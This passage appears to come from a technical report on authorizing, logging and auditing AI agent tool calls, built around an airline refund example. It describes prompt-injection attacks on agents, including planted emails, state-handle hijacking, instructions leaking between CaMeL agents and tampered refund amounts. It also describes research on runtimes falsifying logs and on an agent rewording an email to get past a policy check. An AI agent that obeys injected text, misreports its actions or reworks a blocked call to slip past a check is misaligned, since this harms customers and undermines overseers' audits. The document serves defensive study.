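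These fields are accurate only if every agent requests a replacement token. An agent that forwards the old token leaves itself out of the chain, so Raut makes replacement mandatory wherever a service relies on the hop count or the assurance level. Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that replacement may defeat the main purpose of a transaction token, which is to carry facts unchanged from start to finish. They also forbid replacing an expired token, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a customer's answer would probably have to start again from the access token.

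The two proposals for agents also define `act` differently. In Raut's draft, `act` always identifies the agent that first received the user's authority. Under McGuinness's rules, the token service adds a new outer `act` when the work passes to another actor. A refund service that reads `act` to identify its caller could therefore get the wrong answer unless its developers know which rules the issuer follows.

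None of these documents is a finished standard. Raut's is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its current version dates from October 2026 and expires on May 4, 2027. McGuinness's is also an individual draft, and its March 2026 version was due to expire on October 2. The underlying transaction token draft is further along, as the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on it by August and planned to submit it for approval in December 2026.

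### Tasks that no human started

Suppose the airline runs an agent every night to rebook passengers from cancelled flights. No customer is logged in, so there is no customer token to exchange. In Raut's scheme, the agent logs in with its own credentials, `sub` normally names the agent, and there is no `act` claim. The originator field still shows which agent began the work.

A missing `act` claim does not prove that a task began this way, because some tokens from human logins also lack it. A service has to check `sub` as well.

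The ownership check would block all of the night agent's work, because the agent owns no reservations. The airline needs a separate rule for this job, such as one that lets the agent change only bookings on flights the airline has cancelled. That is safer than exempting the agent from the check altogether.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues also allow a scheduled program to request a token in a particular user's name, which they call impersonation. The ownership check then passes, although the user was not involved. The program may name the user in an unsigned JSON object. To prevent misuse, the token service must authenticate the program and decide whether it may obtain such a token.

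An agent makes this riskier because, if the model chooses which passenger to act for, its output again determines the identity in the token. Ordinary code should read the passenger list for the cancelled flight and request a token for each passenger before the model starts work on that passenger's booking.

### MCP's state handles

Until July 2026, MCP had its own sessions. A server could assign a session ID, which the client sent back in a header with each request. The version released on July 28 removed sessions and the opening handshake, so that any copy of a server can answer any request without shared storage (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

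A server that needs to keep data between calls issues a state handle, an identifier for the stored data. Model Context Protocol specifies that later calls pass the handle back as an ordinary tool argument. For example, when user u-204 starts to rebook a flight, the tool server saves the draft itinerary and returns the handle `rb-1041`, which the model includes in its next call.

The announcement presents this as an improvement because the model can pass a visible handle from one tool to another. But the handle is now part of the conversation, so it can leak through a shared transcript, and text in an email can lead the model to use a different handle.

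MCP's security guidance calls the resulting attack state handle hijacking. Another customer, u-377, gets the handle `rb-1040` for their own draft, guesses that `rb-1041` exists, and asks the agent to continue with it. If the tool server looks up the data by handle alone, it opens u-204's itinerary and lets u-377 change it.

The remedy is to store the data under the verified user ID and the handle together:

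```text
user  = sub claim of the verified token
state = storage[user + ":" + handle]
if state does not exist: refuse the call
```

The server saved u-204's draft under `u-204:rb-1041`. If u-377 presents the handle `rb-1041`, the server looks for `u-377:rb-1041` and finds nothing. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends, but does not require, storing the data under the user ID. It also recommends expiry dates and random handles, which are hard to guess.

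This remedy works only if the token identifies the customer. If every call arrives under `svc-agent`, the server stores every draft under the same name, and u-377 can open u-204's draft. The user ID also doesn't separate two conversations with the same customer, so an airline that wants to keep a draft within s-77 has to add the session ID from the verified token to the storage key.

A server without protocol sessions can still keep the first user's credential in memory and use it for everyone, so the new version does not necessarily fix the fault that Huang and colleagues measured a few months earlier.

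### Tying calls to a signed message

Customer u-204 may log in, ask one question and leave, while the login token stays valid and the agent keeps making calls. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that ties each tool call to a recent message from the user.

Each user has a secret key, and the gateway holds a copy. The user's software signs every message with an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. The signature covers the user ID, the session ID, a hash of the message, the time and a random number. The gateway rejects a message if its time is more than 300 seconds off, the signature is wrong, or the random number has appeared before. This last check stops an attacker from recording a message and sending it again.

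The first valid message binds the session to its sender, and the gateway refuses messages from anyone else in that session. The runtime must attach the ID of the latest valid message to every tool call, and the ID expires after a set time. The gateway then checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments are allowed, and whether the user has exceeded a rate limit. All of this runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials.

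Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, with five runs per scenario, and counted a scenario as an attempt if the model made the dangerous call in any run. The 14 models that completed all the scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded. As Kodathala acknowledges, this result provides little evidence about signed messages, because the test treated the attacker as a user without owner rights and the policy denied such users the dangerous tools.

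Another test isolates the effect of identity better. It used nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the five it missed, someone posed as the owner and used a tool the owner legitimately needs, so no rule about arguments could distinguish the impostor from the owner. A version with delegation tokens but no argument rules blocked none, though such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy. Kodathala built simplified versions of the rival designs for this comparison instead of running the original systems.

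The limits were clearest on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway used a list of approved payees to block all seven calls that served the attacker. Checking identity made no difference, because those calls came from the legitimate user's own session. The list also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. For the airline, this means signed messages would help stop the hotel's email from cancelling a stranger's R-7040. But if the email asked for the cancellation of R-5113, the call would have the right user, session and owner, and it would pass.

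The gateway also has to be the only route to the tools. When Kodathala left two runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those instead, and the gateway never received a call. Because the gateway holds a copy of each user's key, it could forge that user's messages, so an outsider who distrusts the operator could not rely on its records. And if the airline kept its customers' keys on the agent's machine, anyone who took over that machine could sign as any customer.

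Scheduled jobs fit this design badly because no user has just sent a message. Kodathala allows for a designated system identity with its own role, so the airline would still need a separate rule for what its night agent may do.

### Shared channels

In a group chat, the person who opened the session may not be the person making a request. Suppose u-204 opens a support chat, and a travelling companion in the chat, u-118, asks the agent to cancel R-5113. If the runtime uses the token of whoever opened the chat, the call goes out in u-204's name and passes the ownership check.

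Kodathala's gateway would reject u-118's message, because the session already belongs to u-204. This is safe, but it means a group chat cannot be a single session. The airline could instead give each participant a session and have the runtime use the token of the person who sent the latest message. u-118's request would then fail the ownership check.

A gap remains if the model still receives the whole conversation. Suppose u-204 next writes "yes, go ahead" to accept a seat change the agent had offered. The model may take this as approval of u-118's request and cancel the flight with u-204's token. The runtime could prevent this by giving the model only the messages of the person it is acting for, but then the agent could not follow the group's discussion.

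## Recording tool calls so that they can be traced

A month after the cancellation, u-204 writes to the airline and denies requesting it. The token that identified the customer was valid for only five minutes, so the airline can't settle the dispute by checking the token again. It has to rely on what its programs recorded when the call ran.

### What one record contains

An investigator needs to find out which customer the call was for, which agent made it, what task it belonged to and what it changed. The following record covers all of this:

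```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e5a90b2d84f36a1c07e9d5b3f2864",
  "call": "3fa29c1b7e604d58",
  "parent": "91d0b64ee2a7485c",
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:01:37Z",
  "user": "u-204",
  "agent": "service-agent",
  "session": "s-77",
  "model": "example-model-2026-11-03",
  "tool": {
    "name": "cancel_reservation",
    "version": "1.4",
    "definition_sha256": "b81f...92"
  },
  "arguments": { "reservation_id": "R-5113", "refund_usd": 420 },
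  "intent": "int-310",
  "policy": { "version": "cancel-7", "decision": "allow" },
  "approval": "apr-52",
  "result": { "status": "cancelled", "refund": "rf-610" }
}
```

The `intent` field points to the approved intent, which records what u-204 authorized the agent to do. The `parent` field identifies the runtime step that sent the call. If a sub-agent had sent it, an investigator could follow these links back to the agent that delegated the work.

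No single program has direct access to all of this information. For example, the tool server gets the user, agent and session from the verified token, but it cannot observe which model wrote the call.

| Field | Best source | What the airline cannot find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| `user` | Tool server | Which customer the call was for |
| `agent` | Tool server | Whether an agent cancelled the booking or the customer did so on the website |
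| `session` | Tool server | Which conversation led to the call |
| `model` | Runtime | Whether wrong cancellations began with a new model version |
| `tool` | Runtime and tool server | Which code ran, and which description the model read |
| `arguments` | Tool server | Which booking, and how much money |
| `intent` | Tool server | Whether u-204 had asked for a cancellation or only for a price |
| `policy` | Tool server | Whether the rules in force at the time permitted the call |
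| `approval` | Tool server | Whether anyone confirmed the call |
| `result` | Database | Whether the cancellation and refund happened |
| `time` | Each program | Whether the approval came before the call or after it |
| `parent` | Runtime | Which step or sub-agent the call came from |

A server can change a tool's description after installation, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, so the description needs a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The runtime should compute the digest, since a malicious server could report a false one.

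Some proposed standards do not require logs to include a tool call's arguments. The minimum audit fields in one IETF draft on agent identity include the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list does not require the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. With only those fields, the airline could show that the agent cancelled something for u-204, but not which booking.

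One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule undecidable from the record. If the airline requires a confirmation for every refund but does not log confirmations, its log cannot show whether the agent followed the rule. The lack of a logged confirmation does not prove a violation, because the customer may have confirmed the refund.

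### Joining the records of several programs

The runtime, the tool server and the database each keep their own log, and thousands of calls may pass through them a minute. A trace identifier lets an investigator find the entries that belong to the same task. The runtime creates one random identifier for the task, and every program writes it in its own log and passes it on with its requests.

Model Context Protocol reserves a place for this in a request's metadata, using a web standard called W3C Trace Context. The airline's client would add:

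```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b2d84f36a1c07e9d5b3f2864-91d0b64ee2a7485c-01"
}
```

The value contains a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the step that sent the request, and a set of flags. The tool server copies the trace identifier into `trace_id` and the step identifier into `parent`. It also has to pass the trace identifier to the database, or the call can't be traced past an entry that shows only `svc-agent`.

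Like a session ID that the runtime attaches, a trace identifier helps an investigator find records but does not prove who sent a request.

### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

When an agent writes "I have cancelled your reservation", that sentence is model output, and the model can produce it after a failed call or without making a call. The same is true of explanations that a model gives later, like the PocketOS agent's "confession".

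The runtime's log is better evidence because ordinary code writes it, but the runtime is still recording its own actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Three kept an append-only log, but the runtime itself wrote it, and the other 13 lacked even that.

They then tested whether careful reading could make up for this. They altered one passage in each of 115 records of coding runs and gave the altered and original versions to separate readers. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The models were good at naming the software fault the agent had worked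 on, which makes their failure to notice alterations easy to overlook.

A second record, written outside the runtime, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the runtime and the model, along with every process started and every file changed. A program then compared this log with the runtime's record to find events that were missing from the runtime's record or had been falsely added to it. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method may be harder to apply to long jobs.

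The outside log also has to cover actions, not just conversation. In another experiment, the researchers made the runtime change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic contained the same false result. The log of processes held the test program's actual exit code, so it exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The airline could use its reservation database as a second source, matching the tool server's records against the database's cancellations each night. A cancellation with no matching tool record may mean that a call bypassed the tool server, and a record of a successful call with no cancellation in the database means that one of the two logs is wrong. This comparison works only if the agent has a service account that no other program uses. In an illustrative case from Zhao, a mail gateway shows four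 emails from an agent's account while the agent's log lists three. Because a person could also have used the account, the auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how programs report their activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. If every vendor used the same field names, the airline could search the logs of several runtimes with one query.

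OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool and recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier. The arguments and the result are optional, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The span has no fields for the user, the policy decision or the approval, so the airline would have to add its own. For calls to the model, the conventions include both the model name the program requested and the name of the model that replied, which is useful because a general model name can refer to different versions over time.

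These conventions are not stable. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had made no official release there by August 21. An airline that adopts them now should record which version it uses and expect field names to change.

Tracing systems are also built mainly to find faults and slow operations, and many keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to measure delays, but the airline cannot answer u-204's complaint if it discarded the relevant trace. Audit records therefore need separate storage that keeps every call.

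### Hash chains and outside anchors

Someone who can edit the log could change the refund from $420 to $240. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short digest, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same digest. For each record r_i, the logging program computes

```text
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

where `||` means that the program joins the previous hash and the new record before hashing them. In a simple implementation from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the first record uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A verification program repeats the whole calculation and reports the first mismatch.

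Suppose record 2 contains the refund. If someone changes the amount, the record no longer matches h_2. If they also replace h_2, h_3 no longer matches, because the program computed it from the old h_2. To hide the edit, they have to recompute every later hash. The program has to write each record in a fixed format before hashing it, since even reordering the fields would change the hash.

The chain has serious gaps. An attacker with write access to the whole log can recompute all the hashes, since the formula contains no secret. Deleting the most recent records leaves a shorter chain that still passes verification. The chain also can't reveal calls that the runtime never logged.

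Outside anchoring closes part of this gap. At intervals, the airline sends the latest hash and the number of records to a party it does not control. If someone later rewrites the log or cuts off its end, the chain will no longer contain the anchored hash at that position. Records made since the last anchor remain unprotected, so *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings. Who holds the anchor also matters because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, outsiders who rely on a log kept inside the operator's own systems still have to trust the operator.

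| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | With an outside anchor | Comparison with the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a record but not the later hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected only for facts the database also holds |
| Someone edits a record and recomputes the chain | Missed | Detected if the record was already anchored | Detected only for facts the database also holds |
| Someone cuts off the end | Missed | Detected up to the last anchor | Detected for completed cancellations |
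| The program never logs a cancellation | Missed | Missed | Detected |

Dai and colleagues tested the last of these problems by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's runtime and making the runtime write false records. It left out a model reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28. Digital signatures can't show that entries are true or complete either, only who signed them and that nobody has changed them since.

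Zhao points out that if the approval log is complete, one unapproved refund would disprove the airline's claim that a person approves every refund its agent makes. To support the claim, the airline needs evidence that it recorded every refund, and a chain over the airline's own entries cannot provide that.

### Refused calls

Airlines have reason to log refused calls, even though these change nothing. If the hotel's email leads the agent to try to cancel R-7040 and the tool server refuses, the refusal may be the only sign of an attack. A series of refusals can also show that an agent is trying different arguments until one passes.

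In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A log containing only the sent email would show an ordinary approved action, with no sign that the agent had reworded the email to get past a check.

Refused calls are missing from some real logs. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. Dai and colleagues found that when the model sent several in one reply, the runtime rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. These rejections, together with those for invalid arguments, left calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

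The tool server should record its decision before it forwards a call and add the result afterwards. If it waits until the end to write anything and crashes halfway, u-204 could lose the booking without any record of the call. With an early entry, the investigator finds an allowed call with an unknown result and can check the database. This need not add much delay, since Nian and colleagues report that a system which checked each call and wrote signed, chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls.

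### Secrets, redaction and retention

A detailed log is also a collection of private information. Tool arguments can contain medical details, home addresses, passwords and the full text of emails. The log may be easier to steal than the original data, especially if many engineers can read it.

Credentials should never enter the log, because removing one later would break the hash chain. The airline can record a token's identifier instead of the token, and its code can remove known secret fields before writing and hashing the record.

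For other sensitive arguments, the log can hold a digest while the original is kept in a separate store with stricter access controls. OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately in production systems. But a plain digest hides short, predictable values poorly. If reservation numbers are an R followed by four digits, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. A keyed digest such as an HMAC prevents this as long as the key stays out of the log.

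Privacy law may require the airline to delete data that the chain appears to need. Kodathala's gateway computes its hashes from digests of the content, so it can clear the encrypted contents of old rows while keeping the rows themselves, and the chain can still be verified. It also logs each deletion. Because the digests remain, someone might still be able to guess short values from them, unless the digests use a key that the airline later destroys.

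The airline should keep the records for as long as customers can dispute a charge, and give access only to people who investigate complaints or incidents. Deleting everything after a week would protect privacy, but then the airline couldn't answer u-204's complaint.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

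A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The airline's agent probably falls outside both groups, because cancelling bookings for customers is not a listed use.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 is much less specific than the airline's record. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not mention tool arguments or policy decisions, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article does not require cryptographic tamper evidence. So a company could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to show who authorized a particular call.

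Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

### Logging does not prevent a call

A complete log of the PocketOS deletion would have identified the agent, the token and the volume, but it would not have saved the data. Errico (2026) argues in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* for checking actions before they run, because analysing logs afterwards cannot reverse a permanent change.

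The airline can set the tool server to reject any call it cannot record. This prevents untraceable calls, but the agent can still make wrong ones.

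## Checking a call against what the user approved

The token in session s-77 lets the agent cancel any of u-204's reservations, including R-5120, a second flight in the same week. The token has to be this broad because the airline cannot know at login what the customer will ask for. The tool server needs a record of the customer's request to compare with the call, so that it can tell whether the customer asked for that cancellation.

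That record is the approved intent. It contains the purpose of the task, the operations the agent may use, the objects they may affect, limits on amounts and numbers, and an expiry time. For the request to cancel R-5113 and refund $420, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "int-310",
  "user": "u-204",
  "agent": "service-agent",
  "session": "s-77",
  "request_sha256": "5d0c...e1",
  "purpose": "Cancel reservation R-5113 and refund the fare",
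  "operations": ["get_reservation", "cancel_reservation"],
  "objects": { "reservation_id": ["R-5113"] },
  "limits": { "refund_usd": 420, "cancellations": 1 },
  "issued": "2026-12-05T10:01:05Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T10:16:05Z"
}
```

The tool server can check a call against every field except `purpose`, which is for people who read the record later. A call to cancel R-5120 now fails, even though u-204 owns that booking. A refund of $4,200 also fails, as does any call after 10:16.

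### Task permission can only narrow standing permission

An approved intent must never give an agent a power it did not already have. The rule is

```text
allowed = standing permissions ∩ task permissions
```

Standing permissions cover what the agent may do for this user in any conversation. Task permissions come from the approved intent. A call needs both:

| Call | Standing permission | Task permission | Result |
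|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel R-5113 and refund $420 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Cancel R-5120, also owned by u-204 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Cancel R-7040, owned by u-311 | No | No | Refused |
| Cancel R-7040 after someone lists it in int-310 by mistake | No | Yes | Refused |

The rule only partly limits the damage from a badly written intent. If int-310 listed R-5120 by mistake, the call would go through, because u-204 may cancel that booking. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. The agent can never exceed its standing permissions, whatever the intent contains. It stays within the user's request only if the intent is accurate and the system correctly predicts what each call will do.

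### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang call their version of this record an intent certificate. A gateway between the agent and its tools issues it and enforces it as follows:

1. The gateway derives the certificate from the logged-in user's message and trusted metadata. Attachments, web pages, tool results, stored memory and the agent's earlier replies cannot add anything to it. Rules, a language model or a mixture of the two sort the request into classes such as read, create, delete and export. They also extract the objects and limits it mentions, and give a confidence score.
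2. The gateway ties the certificate to the user, the application and the application's key, and sets an expiry time.
3. It combines the certificate with the standing policy and removes tools the request does not need from the list that the model receives.
4. When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the type of tool, the objects in the arguments and the predicted effect with the certificate.
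5. If the call falls outside the certificate, the gateway refuses it or asks the user to clarify. A call that fits may run at once if the risk is low and the confidence high. Otherwise the gateway saves it as a draft for review, calculates its effect in advance, or asks for confirmation.

In the airline's case, the agent reads the hotel's email after step 1, so the email's instruction to cancel R-7040 comes too late to change the certificate. The check on the arguments in step 4 stops that cancellation. Hiding tools would not, because the agent needs the same tool for R-5113. In a small scripted test with seven attack or ambiguous tasks, hiding tools alone let two unsafe calls run, and checking the calls alone let none run. Hiding tools still gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

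Some requests need more than one certificate. If u-204 writes "find my duplicate bookings and cancel the one I pick", the first certificate covers only the search. The gateway issues a second certificate for the cancellation once u-204 has picked a booking.

### When a model writes the certificate

Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway with certificates they had written themselves. Across 74 attack or ambiguous tasks, it left no unneeded high-risk tool visible and accepted no call outside the request. This shows little more than that the enforcement code works, because the same people wrote the tasks and the correct certificates. Even without certificates, the underlying gateway let no unsafe call take effect in this test, because it held risky calls as drafts.

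Writing accurate certificates was the hard part. Three open-weight models put requests in the right class 73% to 85% of the time, but extracted the right objects and ranges only 18% to 58% of the time. If a model recognizes a refund request but omits the $420 limit, its certificate allows a refund of any size.

The researchers then ran the whole system, with the same three models writing the certificates and proposing the calls. None of the 198 attack or ambiguous runs ended in an unsafe action, but in 40 of them the gateway accepted a draft that went beyond the request. In 24 of these, the certificate had no limit, or too loose a limit, on what the agent could create. The other 16 involved a deletion disguised as the creation of a record. A draft changes nothing by itself, but a busy reviewer might approve it.

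Ordinary work suffered severely. In 108 runs of legitimate tasks, the agent never finished a task without review, and only 36 runs produced a usable draft. Most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed call. According to a reanalysis of the logs, stricter handling of limits would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the usable drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote the stricter rules after seeing the failures, so the rules might work less well on new failures.

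The delay came from the models. In a local test without them, the certificate checks raised the median request time from 0.17 to 0.25 milliseconds. With models included, the slowest 5% of runs took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model. The study did not test the same models behind the gateway without certificates, so it cannot show how much of the safety came from the certificates.

One way to deal with fallible certificates is to have a model draft the permissions and ordinary code check the draft. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes this for short-lived permissions, with rules on which source may fill in which field. For example, a document the agent reads should not determine where data is sent. The code can reject a field filled in from the wrong source, but it can't detect that the model misunderstood the user.

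### CASA

Zhu and Wang trust the gateway and distrust the model. El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, also distrust the runtime, which could alter a call on its way from the model to the tool server. Their design, Continuous Agent Semantic Authorization (CASA), surrounds the runtime with a layer that intercepts all its traffic. Five controls compare messages exactly:

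- The tool descriptions that the runtime sends to the model must match those from the tool server.
- The runtime may call a tool only if the model's last reply asked for a tool call.
- The tool's name must be the one the model gave.
- The arguments must also match the model's.
- The result that the runtime passes to the model must match what the tool server returned.

These controls would catch a runtime that turned $420 into $4,200, but not a model that follows instructions in the hotel's email, because the runtime would be passing on the model's request unchanged. CASA therefore adds a two-stage semantic check. One model call briefly summarizes the user's task from the conversation. A second call receives that summary with the requested tool's name and description, and decides whether the tool suits the task.

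El Helou and colleagues tested the semantic check on simulated conversations. In some, the assistant had a secret instruction to call an irrelevant tool while appearing helpful. The table gives the error rates on the hardest of their datasets, with the same model performing both stages:

| Model | Irrelevant calls allowed, one user message | Irrelevant calls allowed, longer conversation | Relevant calls blocked, one user message | Relevant calls blocked, longer conversation |
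|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 13% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

Every model allowed more irrelevant calls in longer conversations, where the request was spread over several messages. An error rate of 10% to 20% is too high when this is the only check on refunds, and El Helou and colleagues also conclude that semantic checks are not yet sufficient for high-stakes work. The experiments compare four models using the same design. They do not test a rival design or measure the five exact controls.

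A more basic limitation is that the second stage never receives the call's arguments. If u-204 asked to cancel R-5113, a call to cancel R-5120 would pass, because the cancellation tool suits the task. The first stage is also more exposed to injected text than Zhu and Wang's, because its input can include assistant replies and tool results. That text could end up in the description of what the user wanted.

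CASA also judges each tool separately, so it may block a harmless first step. For example, the agent may need to look up the fare rules before cancelling, but CASA may block the lookup because it is not itself a cancellation.

### MetaPermit

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, handle such first steps with a finer set of labels. For each proposed call, a model answers five questions:

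- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the request directly, as a prerequisite or as optional support, or is it misaligned with the request?
- Does the request justify the arguments?

The model does not decide whether the call may run. Ordinary code applies the first of these rules that matches its answers:

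| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user did not ask for an action | Deny |
| 2 | The request is incomprehensible | Deny |
| 3 | The tool is misaligned | Deny |
| 4 | The request does not justify the arguments | Deny |
| 5 | The request is ambiguous and the risk is high | Deny |
| 6 | The tool is only supporting and the risk is high | Deny |
| 7 | The risk is low | Allow |
| 8 | The request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite | Allow |
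| 9 | Anything else | Deny |

If the hotel's email led the airline's agent to propose cancelling R-7040, the tool would count as direct, since u-204 asked for a cancellation. Rule 4 would then deny the call because the request doesn't mention R-7040. The code also denies the call if the model's answer is unreadable.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which adds open-ended tasks where the agent sometimes has to follow useful instructions from third parties. They ran 7,545 attacks for each of two models, and compared MetaPermit with two defences that fix the agent's plan in advance, CaMeL and IPIGuard:

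| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-235B | Tasks completed, Qwen3-235B | Attacks that succeeded, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tasks completed, MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.49% | 62.37% | 2.85% | 62.77% |
| CaMeL | 0.46% | 42.21% | 0.27% | 25.83% |
| IPIGuard | 3.14% | 41.96% | 0.91% | 30.27% |
| MetaPermit | 0.00% | 50.13% | 0.08% | 53.92% |

The 0.08% is six runs in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and no malicious call ran. These results are good on average, but agents complete far fewer open-ended tasks with MetaPermit. With Qwen3-235B, they completed 45% to 69% of tasks in the three AgentDyn suites without a defence, and 9% to 19% with MetaPermit.

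To test the check separately from the agent, Ma and colleagues gave it 95 malicious calls, together with injected text that revealed the rules and told the model which labels to choose. The check allowed none of the calls. Ma and colleagues describe the first two labels as immune to retrieved text because these labels depend only on the user's request. However, a single model call assigns all five labels and sees the tool results, and the first two changed in the attacker's favour in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. This could be random variation. Assigning those two labels in separate model calls that see only the request would show whether it is.

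MetaPermit's decisions can vary even though its rules are fixed. When the researchers submitted 50 calls 20 times each, it reached the same decision every time for only 42% of them. A model that directly answered "permit" or "deny" did so for 32%. The paper's claim of 31% more consistent decisions comes from these two figures. A customer could therefore make the same request twice and succeed only once. The rules' main advantage is that an investigator can find out which label led to a refusal. Each new call also needs an extra request to a model, which adds a delay that Ma and colleagues want to reduce.

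### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, settles the sequence of calls before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, the system uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. For a customer who wants a cancellation and a summary of the hotel's email, the program might be:

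```python
booking = get_reservation("R-5113")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this email", hotel_email)
cancel_reservation("R-5113", refund_usd=booking.price)
reply(summary)
```

An instruction in the email can change the text stored in `summary`, but it can't add a second cancellation, because the planning model never reads the email. The program that runs the plan also labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against a policy. For example, the airline's policy could require `refund_usd` to come from the reservation database.

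This is a stronger guarantee than a model's judgement can give, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when several agents work together. They asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent handled the summary as untrusted data, but put it into the instructions for the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as its user's request and planned the extra email.

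To fix this, the researchers send instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The gap between agents is therefore real, but the benchmark attacks rarely exploited it.

The larger problem is that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it completed none of the open-ended AgentDyn tasks with either model. On a different set of test cases, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of the defences tested, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter for injected text, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks.

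Part of this performance loss comes from the models. Many of the unfinished runs that Ma and colleagues examined ended after one or two tool calls because the planning model had written a valid but incomplete program. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version of CaMeL reduced performance less as models improved, and only modestly with the strongest ones. Better models probably won't remove the whole loss, because some tasks can't be planned in full until the agent has read something. If u-204 asks the agent to follow the rebooking instructions in an airport notice, the plan depends on the notice.

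### Wrong values in the right call

A call can fit the plan and still have the wrong recipient or amount. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack that causes this "task tampering". In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false claim that the refund should be $1,074.99. The agent already has to issue a refund, so the attacker only needs to change the amount.

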